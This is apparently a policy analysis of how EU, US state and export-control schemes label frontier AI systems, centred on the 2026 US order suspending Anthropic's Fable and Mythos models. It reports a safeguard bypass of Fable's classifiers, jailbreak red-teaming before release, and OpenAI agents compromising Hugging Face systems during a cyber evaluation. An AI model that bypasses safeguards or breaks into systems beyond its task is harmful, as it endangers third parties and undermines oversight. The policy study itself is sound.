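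Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can work only at certain chokepoints. For weights, the chokepoint is the period before release. A license requirement at that stage would make most sense for a model that could give attackers help they can't get from any model already available. Neither TPP nor a count of training operations can identify such a model. BIS would have to test what a model can do and decide which abilities are too dangerous to publish.

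## What labels does the same AI system receive?

Different schemes often give the same AI system labels that have little to do with each other. Three examples are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a small model that ranks job applicants, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anthropic's case is the most unusual, because the US government restricted both models for 18 days under a label that nobody would have predicted from the other schemes.

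### One model, two products

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos, which run the same weights, on June 9. Fable was for the general public and had classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos lacked the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use its models to find and fix flaws in important software.

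In EU terms, Mythos and Fable are two systems built on one general-purpose model, but they differ in how much they can help a hacker. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as developing exploits. Fable scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because Opus was answering the questions. A scheme that classifies the weights has to treat the two products alike, while one that tests the finished product could classify them differently.

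Outsiders don't know how much computation went into the model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count and training methods as undisclosed, so the usual formula can't be used to estimate it. Outsiders can still fairly safely infer that the model has systemic risk under EU law, since Anthropic calls it the most capable model it has trained and the EU category is meant for the most advanced models. California's label is less certain because it depends entirely on whether training took more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI tentatively put an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4, above that threshold.

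Anthropic's own labels concerned other dangers. It treated the model as having crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers help for people with basic training. It decided the model had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers replacing world-class specialists, but found this much harder to judge than for earlier models. In one exercise, six biologists each worked with a language-model expert for 16 hours on a plan to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Anthropic still withheld the higher label, mainly because the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes.

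The sabotage threshold applied to the model, but the threshold for automated AI research did not. Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that led to the government's order.

Before release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. A public bug bounty added more than 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, although the British institute made progress toward one in a short testing period.

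### The order of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a license before it could give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, even inside the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for all customers.

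The letter gave a broad reason. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The narrower reported trigger was that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who considered the bypass serious and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

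In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were just as capable of what the bypass had revealed, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

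Anthropic later tested several weaker models and found that they could reproduce the reported results. Anthropic has an interest in that finding, but some officials apparently reached a similar view. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some of those involved later regarded the document behind the alarm as misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

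It is also unclear who assessed the risk. At a July hearing reported by S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the order had followed an evaluation of the models. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the federal testing center. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is hard to see how CAISI's assessment could have justified the order.

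### Was access to the models an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it now needs a license. BIS had often sent such letters to chip exporters, but *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes this one as the first export control on specific AI models.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. The letter required Anthropic to get a license to serve any foreigner in any country. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about military-intelligence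 users some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for extending it that far.

Lawyers also doubt that answering a prompt counts as an export. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user receives neither, since the weights and code stay on the server and the user gets only an answer. BIS had long held that using software remotely is not an export. In January, the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked it.

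The government could reply that rivals can copy a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this with recovering source code from compiled software, the version of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can do that with a lot of work, but the regulations don't treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

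Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible. He suggested that some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for an attack on a computer network, for example. The published letter weakens that theory because it named the two models but no particular kind of answer. The model weights would fit the law better, but a control on them would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, since ordinary users never receive the weights. Control number 4E091, which was still in the regulations that June but was not enforced, had the same limitation.

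The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could also argue that the regulations exempt software already in wide circulation. Anthropic would have trouble combining this with its other argument, that answering prompts doesn't hand over the model, because then answering prompts for millions of people wouldn't publish the model either.

Christakis thinks the order singled out foreigners because export law was the only tool available at short notice. The government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, but export law gives it no obvious way to stop Americans from using an American product at home. Under the order, an American criminal could have kept using Fable, while a French engineer protecting a hospital's network could not. Christakis's explanation is tentative because he relies on press accounts of private conversations.

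### Foreign testers and users

The order interrupted testing abroad. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order blocked that access days later. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) says the negotiations concerned ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the EU then had to raise the matter with the White House. The British institute had tested the safeguards before release, but Anthropic would now have needed a license to let its foreign staff continue.

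The European Commission began assessing the effect on EU users (Bertuzzi, 2026), and a spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies in the United States to trace every internal tool or automated agent through which a foreign employee might reach the models. One customer, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order.

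ENISA finally began testing Mythos 5 in September. That month, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic didn't explain why, so it isn't clear whether the June order played a part.

### How the order ended

The government first relaxed the order for Mythos, the product with fewer safeguards. On June 26, a second letter removed the license requirement for giving Mythos to a list of approved organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that Anthropic's engagement had "yielded significant progress." The letter also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, but left the restrictions on Fable in place. For the next few days, some American companies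 could use Mythos, while nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable, the version designed to be safe for the public. This makes sense if the government was classifying customers by how much it trusted them.

Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement without saying what would justify it. Other developers therefore couldn't tell from the episode whether their own models might face the same requirement.

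### A small model that ranks job applicants

Suppose the French ranking software from the earlier examples runs on a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^22

That is less than a fifth of the EU's lowest compute threshold and about 1/5,600 of California's. If the vendor adapted the model with a billion tokens of CVs, the training would add 0.1% to the total, far below the EU's one-third guideline for modified models.

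The EU still classifies the software as high-risk because of how it is used. A frontier safety framework would have no reason to track it. Tests under such a framework measure whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, and a model this small would be unlikely to show dangerous abilities in them, even if it ranked women unfairly.

Chip rules would barely affect the model either. Sixty-four H100s running at 40% of peak speed could train it in about eight days. Their combined total processing performance (TPP) is about 1 million, a twelfth of the American limit for rented chips. A vendor with a parent company in Beijing could rent all 64 from a Norwegian data center without the operator needing a license, as long as the data center had no other such customers. But an exporter would need a license to send a single H100 to that vendor's office in Paris.

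Replacing the small model with Fable would not change the high-risk label, but it would make the product depend on US government decisions. On June 12, the software would have stopped working or switched to another model. Greenberg Traurig warns that switching can require a fresh compliance review. Under EU law, products sold before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027 are exempt from those duties unless their design changes significantly. It isn't clear whether an emergency change of model would count.

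### Llama 3.1 405B

Epoch AI estimates that training Llama took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The EU therefore presumes that the model has systemic risk, but its training used too few operations for it to count as a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois.

Meta's own label for Llama is harder to establish. Under Meta's framework, a model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe stays in-house. Anyone can download Llama, so Meta presumably judges that it wouldn't give that much help. The EU's presumption doesn't contradict that judgment, because the presumption is based on compute and Meta can still try to rebut it.

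An order like the one in June would have little effect on Llama, because its weights are already public and Meta can't switch off other people's copies. The Commerce Department could force Fable offline in an evening because the model ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled.

### The labels compared

In the table, "established" means the public record or the wording of a rule settles the answer. "Inferred" means the answer depends on indirect evidence, and "undisclosed" means the developer hasn't published the necessary figure. The ranking model is hypothetical, so its size counts as established.

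| Scheme or measure | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Small ranking model | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Undisclosed | 1.8 × 10^22 (established) | 3.8 × 10^25 (established) |
| EU rules on use | Depends on each product's terms and advertising (inferred) | High-risk (established) | No label for weights alone (established) |
| EU rules on models | Systemic risk (inferred) | Probably not general-purpose (inferred) | Presumed systemic risk (established) |
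| California's frontier rules | Frontier model (inferred) | Not covered (established) | Not covered (established) |
| Developer's framework | Lower weapons threshold treated as crossed, no cyber threshold (established) | No relevant threshold (inferred) | Below Meta's limit for release (inferred) |
| US export rules on models | License for access by foreign nationals, June 12 to 30 (established) | No license (inferred) | No license, because the weights are public (established) |
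| US export rules on chips | No license for an American developer's chips at home (inferred) | Below the limit for rented chips (established) | No license for an American developer's chips at home (inferred) |

Llama is an example of the mildest form of incompatibility, in which only the labels differ. Its training compute is enough to determine both its European and its Californian label. For Fable, the only obstacle to converting one label into the other is that Anthropic has not published the model's training compute.

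The mismatch is more serious for the ranking tool, because there is no rule for deriving its high-risk label from its compute or test results. Anthropic's weapons thresholds have a similar problem, because they depend on how much the model helps people in trials, which can't be inferred from its training compute or sales materials.

Whether Fable is high-risk under the EU's rules on use is uncertain for a different reason. Anthropic's system card refers to a usage policy that bans some uses and sets requirements for others it labels high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, allowing high-risk uses with conditions might not count as consistently excluding them, depending on the policy's exact terms.

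### Did the June order create a conflict of duties?

A real conflict would most likely come from the AI Office's power to demand access to a model under Article 92 of the AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a provider who refuses can be fined. However, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, this power began on August 2, 2026, almost five weeks after Lutnick withdrew the order, so the AI Office could not have used it in June.

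Even after August 2, Anthropic could have applied for the license the order required to let European officials test the model. It would have faced a conflict only if the Commerce Department had refused the license or taken longer to decide than the AI Office was willing to wait.

Anthropic's legal provider in the European Economic Area is an Irish subsidiary, and according to the Harvard essay, the American definition of a foreign person includes entities not incorporated in the United States. Together, these facts suggest that in June Anthropic needed a license to let its own subsidiary use a model for which that subsidiary was answerable under EU law. The EU's duties to evaluate models and report serious incidents already applied, so the order would have made compliance awkward. It was probably still possible, because the American parent could probably have run the tests itself and sent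 the results to Ireland, and with both models offline there was little new use to monitor.

The June order applied a label that no other scheme predicted. Training compute could not have predicted it, because other models above the same thresholds stayed on sale. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold. OpenAI's framework had one, and OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity since February, but the Commerce Department had not required a license for that model. The United States also had no official category for models with dangerous cyber abilities. Ten days before the June order, President Trump had issued an executive order that gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test for designating "covered frontier models" and disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

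## Which AI systems escape the categories meant for them?

The systems most likely to escape are capable models that took relatively little computation to train. Lawmakers chose training compute as a stand-in for ability, but developers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less compute. Models from companies with revenue under $500 million, models that only their developer uses, and products whose makers judge them not to be high-risk can also avoid the strictest duties. The gap between compute and ability is well documented, but most of the evidence that systems escape in these other ways is still predictive.

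### Why compute and ability come apart

Better algorithms and training data let developers train more capable models with the same computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, compares OpenAI's GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released five years later. Both took about the same computation to train, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Ho calculates from such comparisons that the computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year.

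Distillation can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its parent, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a developer could distill a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations into one that took only 9 × 10^24. The parent's training doesn't count toward the smaller model's total, so the smaller model would fall below both the American and the upper European thresholds. The ratio may be quite different for modern models. At 4%, the smaller model would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the upper European threshold but below the American one.

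A model can also do better if it does more computation each time someone uses it, for example by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and choosing the best. The thresholds don't include this computation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, using illustrative numbers, that an ability that would normally take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 in a model that does more computation on each question. Customers often choose how long a model works on a problem, so the same model can be more capable for one customer than for another.

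OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 at coding and search, though it probably took less computation to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers once used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, as for the later stages. In 2024 they found ways to use those later stages to teach models to reason, which cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could match a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train. CSIS lists three models above 10^26 operations, including GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. All of these figures are estimates, so GPT-5 may still have crossed the American threshold.

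### How soon a fixed threshold misses an ability

Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of ten each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between two and 50. Other estimates vary just as widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, found a factor of 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, compared with about three in an older study of 2012 to 2023. A reader objected in the paper's online discussion that the high figures came mainly from including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training, so later models could easily look efficient by comparison.

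Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and it is the first that can break into a well-defended corporate network without help. If the computation needed for that ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer needs:

C = 3 × 10^26 ÷ g^t

The table shows how long it takes for C to fall below each threshold.

| Yearly reduction (g) | Below 10^26 (California, New York, Illinois) | Below 10^25 (EU) |
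|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 months | 4.9 years |
| 10 | 6 months | 18 months |
| 50 | 3 months | 10 months |

By Ho's best guess, a competitor could therefore, about six months after the original, build an equally capable hacking model that falls outside the American frontier laws. Even at the slowest rate in the table, this would take less than two years.

These times are rough, partly because the estimates rely on benchmark scores. Developers can train a model to do well on a benchmark without making it equally good at real work, and hacking may not get cheaper as fast as answering exam questions. The savings may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Ho, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations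 and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If larger runs benefit more, small developers will catch up more slowly than the table suggests. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so they are weak evidence about runs ten million times larger.

Whether a law fails by missing a model depends on the law's purpose. The EU's systemic-risk category is for models that match the most advanced ones, so a model that has only caught up with last year's best may not belong in it. California defines catastrophic risk by numbers of deaths and dollars of damage, which don't change as the technology improves. A model that could help kill 50 people doesn't become safer when someone trains a better one, and it may be more dangerous once many companies can afford to build it. Efficiency gains are therefore a bigger problem for California's law than for the EU's, even apart from California's higher threshold.

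### How New York, California and the EU responded

New York tried to cover distilled models directly. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its training computation cost more than $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators were reacting to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. The timing fits, because the New York State Senate's March version already defined distillation.

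The clause probably wouldn't have covered DeepSeek-R1, though. It applied only if training the parent model had taken more than 10^26 operations, and Maldonado dates the first such model to February 2025, a month after R1's release. The act's duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models, so the clause would mainly have affected cheap models from companies that had already trained expensive ones. A startup that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have had none of those duties, even though its model counted as a frontier model.

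The 2026 amendments removed the distillation clause, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes Governor Hochul's complaint that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." CSIS suggests that legislators also saw that the clause would miss small, powerful models made in other ways. This is a guess about their motives, but a fair criticism of the clause.

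According to CSIS, a pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would instead apply to a developer that spent more than $5 million on computation for a model and more than $100 million on all its models over the previous year. This test would cover a big company's cheap models regardless of how it made them, but would still leave out a startup with $6 million.

California considered a more flexible definition of a large developer and then dropped it. *SB 53*, a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version of the bill that let the attorney general update the definition every year. If smaller developers, or ones well behind the leaders, turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general had to send the legislature a proposal for dealing with them, but could not add them to the definition without a new law. CSIS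 compares this with the AI Office's power to designate smaller models, but that overstates the attorney general's power, which was only to recommend covering these developers.

Before the bill passed, legislators removed the attorney general's power to update the definition. According to the committee's September analysis, this was one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The state's Department of Technology now reviews the definitions each year and makes recommendations to the legislature.

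The EU kept the power to designate a model below the threshold without passing new legislation. The AI Office could designate an efficient model that took 8 × 10^24 operations to train and rivals the best available. It would have more trouble designating one that had only just acquired a dangerous ability the best models had two years earlier, because the Commission has to find that a model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A model that lags behind would probably need a very large number of users to qualify.

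### Frontier developers with low revenue

In July 2025, California's legislators proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million for the heaviest duties, such as writing a safety framework. They wanted to avoid overburdening startups, and raised the threshold to $500 million by September.

Frontier developers below the limit still have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. Under the text the New York State Senate (2026) adopted, they must report an incident within 72 hours and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

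The revenue test also lags behind a company's growth because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Suppose a startup earns $400 million in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028. It would not count as a large developer until January 2029, even if it had released its most powerful model in early 2028. A subsidiary of a large company can't benefit from this delay, since the law includes the revenue of affiliated companies.

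There may not yet be any AI systems in this gap. The three models above 10^26 operations on CSIS's list came from OpenAI and xAI, and CSIS reports that both companies project revenue in the billions.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a model for its own research or programming without ever selling it. New York's original bill counted this as deployment, with exceptions for uses such as training and evaluating the model, and barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party. Developers have to publish a transparency report only for models they deploy, so they can keep a model they use only internally out of public view.

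Large developers must still manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around its overseers. In New York, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments every three months, or on another agreed schedule. California's SB 53 has a similar rule. The July version of the bill would have made developers publish these assessments, but the final version keeps them confidential.

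Smaller frontier developers have neither duty. A company with revenue of $300 million could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, use it only in-house, and have little to report to New York unless something went badly wrong. This case is also hypothetical, but models can cause harm outside a company before anyone buys them. For example, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation in 2026. OpenAI's revenue is far above the limit, however, so the duties on internal use apply to it.

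The EU may leave a smaller gap. Ansari cites earlier research that found the AI Act covers systems used internally, with narrow exceptions, but he adds that regulators have barely worked out how to apply the Act to them.

### Providers that assess their own systems

A provider that decides for itself whether its hiring tool qualifies for the EU's exemption knows the product best, but it also saves money if the tool qualifies. The high-risk duties for such tools don't begin until December 2027, so it is too early to know how often providers will get this wrong.

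Paz (2025) predicts in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies will split up or rebrand high-risk systems without making them much safer. Paz gives general reasons to expect this but no data. The Commission's draft guidelines already address part of the problem by treating systems that jointly influence a decision as one system.

Registration should also help, because regulators will have a list of the providers that claimed the exemption. Providers that decide their product was never on the list of sensitive uses will be harder to spot, because they have no exemption to register.

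### Do companies stop just short of thresholds?

French labor law offers a precedent that researchers have measured. Companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found a large cluster of French firms just below 50 employees between 1995 and 2007. American firms showed no such cluster.

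Their model explains which firms stop growing. A firm with n workers and a manager of ability α produces αf(n) and pays each worker a wage w. Its profit is:

- αf(n) − wn, with up to 49 workers
- αf(n) − τwn − F, with 50 or more

Here τ is the factor by which the rules multiply the cost of each worker, and F is a fixed cost. A firm that would ideally employ 52 people may earn more by staying at 49, while one that would ideally employ 500 accepts the extra costs. Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor (τ = 1.023). In their main scenario, the resulting loss was 3.4% of GDP, mostly through higher unemployment.

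Later research found that many of the firms had probably grown anyway. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) concluded that a significant proportion of companies understated their size. According to *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, the peak at 49 appears in the sizes that employers declare in tax documents, but not in counts based on individual workers' social security records. If so, 3.4% is probably too high, because the rules held back fewer firms than the tax data suggested. Garicano and colleagues, however, say their results hold when they allow for evasion.

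The under-reporting is a closer parallel to AI than the original finding is. Developers calculate their own training compute, and the public has no equivalent of social security records to check their figures against. A threshold might therefore change the compute figures companies report more than the systems they build.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions a worry that developers will stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. By analogy with the French case, the temptation should be strongest for a company whose next model would slightly exceed the computation threshold. A company that needs ten times as much computation to compete is unlikely to give that up to avoid writing a safety framework, especially if it already has one.

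OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor. Epoch attributes this to pressure from competitors and to the extra time, data and experiments needed to apply the new training methods to a larger model. Avoiding California's SB 53 seems a less likely motive, since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a month before the governor signed the bill.

Public data are too imprecise to show whether AI developers cluster below a threshold. The French researchers could count firms with exactly 49 employees, but Epoch's estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, too much to reliably distinguish a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP from one trained with 1.5 × 10^26. The AI Office can more easily look for a cluster below the European threshold because it can ask providers for their figures.

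### Low-risk models above the line

A compute threshold also covers models that are less capable than expected for their training compute. Epoch gives the example of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 but didn't clearly outperform the best competing models. A developer that trains inefficiently can therefore have more legal duties than a competitor with a better model.

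Maldonado calls this a "compliance tax" but doesn't estimate its size. It should be low for a small frontier developer in New York, because the transparency report has only seven items and the developer can include them in a model card it was going to publish anyway. It should be higher for a large developer, which also needs a safety framework. A mistake is probably more burdensome still in the EU, where the provider has to evaluate the model and protect it from theft even while it contests the systemic-risk label.

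Maldonado forecasts that the frontier category will grow to a couple of hundred models, but the additional ones could still be harmful. If training keeps getting more efficient, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 should be much more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. Anyone who thought the 2025 model needed a safety framework has even more reason to want one for the 2030 model.

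Experience would be a better argument for raising the threshold. CSIS suggests that if models trained with around 10^26 operations go for months without a serious incident, lawmakers might raise it to 10^27. That would exempt developers whose models had proved harmless, but it would also exempt new models between the two figures, including efficient ones more capable than any of those earlier models.

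## Which safety tests are missing, duplicated or not comparable?

Tests of whether a model can help with biological and chemical weapons are the most duplicated, because the EU's code of practice, three US state laws and the leading developers' own frameworks all call for them. Tests of hiring software for discrimination are the clearest gap, because the EU rules that require them don't apply until December 2027. Organizations that test the same model for the same danger often can't use each other's results.

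### Who has to test for what

In the table, "state laws" means the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and "frameworks" means those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

| Risk area | EU code of practice | State laws | Frameworks | EU high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Required | Required | All three | None |
| Cyber attack | Required | Required, for attacks with little human control | OpenAI and Google DeepMind; Anthropic tests without a threshold | None |
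| Loss of control | Required | Required | Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None |
| Harmful manipulation | Required | None | Google DeepMind | Only systems meant to influence votes, from December 2027 |
| Automated AI research | Not named | Not named | All three | None |
| Discrimination | Only if the provider identifies it as a systemic risk | None | None | Required for listed uses such as hiring, from December 2027 |

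The first column follows the list of named risks in ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and the second follows CSIS. "Required" means something stricter in the first column. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers must run state-of-the-art evaluations for each risk, including open-ended tests that might reveal something unexpected. The state laws require large developers to assess catastrophic risks but let them choose the tests.

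The code binds only companies that sign it. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and notes that Meta has not signed. Meta still has to evaluate any model with systemic risk, but it can show that it complies with the AI Act in another way.

The row for automated AI research is nearly empty outside the developers' own frameworks. This gap is odd, since all three companies consider the ability dangerous enough to need a threshold. The code covers it indirectly. Signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones, and must tell the AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But that information does not replace a test of how much research the model could do alone.

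As the top row shows, one model can go through weapons tests by its developer, outside firms and two governments. Some of this repetition is useful, because a tester with no stake in the model's release can catch mistakes that the developer's team had no reason to look for. The code limits pointless repetition by letting developers reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

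### Why results don't transfer

Two tests with the same name may measure different things. Suppose a model scores 90% on a virology quiz whose answers are all in textbooks. Anthropic might still care about that score, because its lower weapons threshold concerns help for people with only basic training, and patiently explaining a textbook to them can help a lot. The score would matter much less in Illinois. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere. An assessor in Illinois would need to know how much the model helps beyond what the textbook already provides.

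Test results also depend on which version was tested. Developers keep training a model while they test it, and they may sell several versions at once. Someone who saw only Fable's cyber scores, which came from an older model's answers, would badly underestimate what the weights Fable shares with Mythos can do.

Testers also differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's abilities, a process called elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories of the EU code must match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. They can do this by giving the model tools, more computation per question or extra training. Otherwise, a low score may show only that the tester tried less hard than someone misusing the model would.

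A made-up example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a model with no safeguards breaks into a practice company network on 10% of its attempts. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the expected score is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If the developer adds a filter that stops 95% of the attempts at random, the chance of success on one attempt falls to 0.5%, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 5%.

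| | One attempt | Any success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 10% | 65% |
| Safeguards on | 0.5% | 5% |

All four scores are correct. OpenAI would want the 65%, because its cyber thresholds concern what the model can do, and a serious attacker would try more than once. A government deciding whether to allow public access to the product would want the 5%, since relying on the 65% might lead it to ban a product whose safeguards work. But if OpenAI relied on the 5%, it might leave dangerous weights poorly protected against thieves, who could remove the filter.

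The 5% figure is probably too low for a real product. Once an attacker finds a way around a filter, the same trick usually works again, so the attempts are not independent.

The four scores would not be enough for Google DeepMind, which would also have to estimate the additional harm in the world. To decide whether the model poses a catastrophic risk under the Illinois text, an assessor would also have to consider whether the model could attack with no meaningful human oversight and do enough harm to meet the law's definition.

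The EU code partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the fully elicited model. They must also tell the AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. From this, an official could often work out why two companies' scores differ. The public usually couldn't, because these reports go to the AI Office.

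### Rules on outside evaluators

The AI Act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, as CSIS points out, but the code does, with two exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find qualified ones after reasonable efforts.

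This was one of the most disputed parts of the code. Companies said it went beyond the Act, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework." The exceptions leave them some room to do so, because a developer initially decides whether its new model resembles a safe one, although it has to justify that decision to the AI Office.

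After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with both versions could produce the whole table in the example above. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

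California and New York require only disclosure, so a large developer can comply by saying that no outside evaluators took part.

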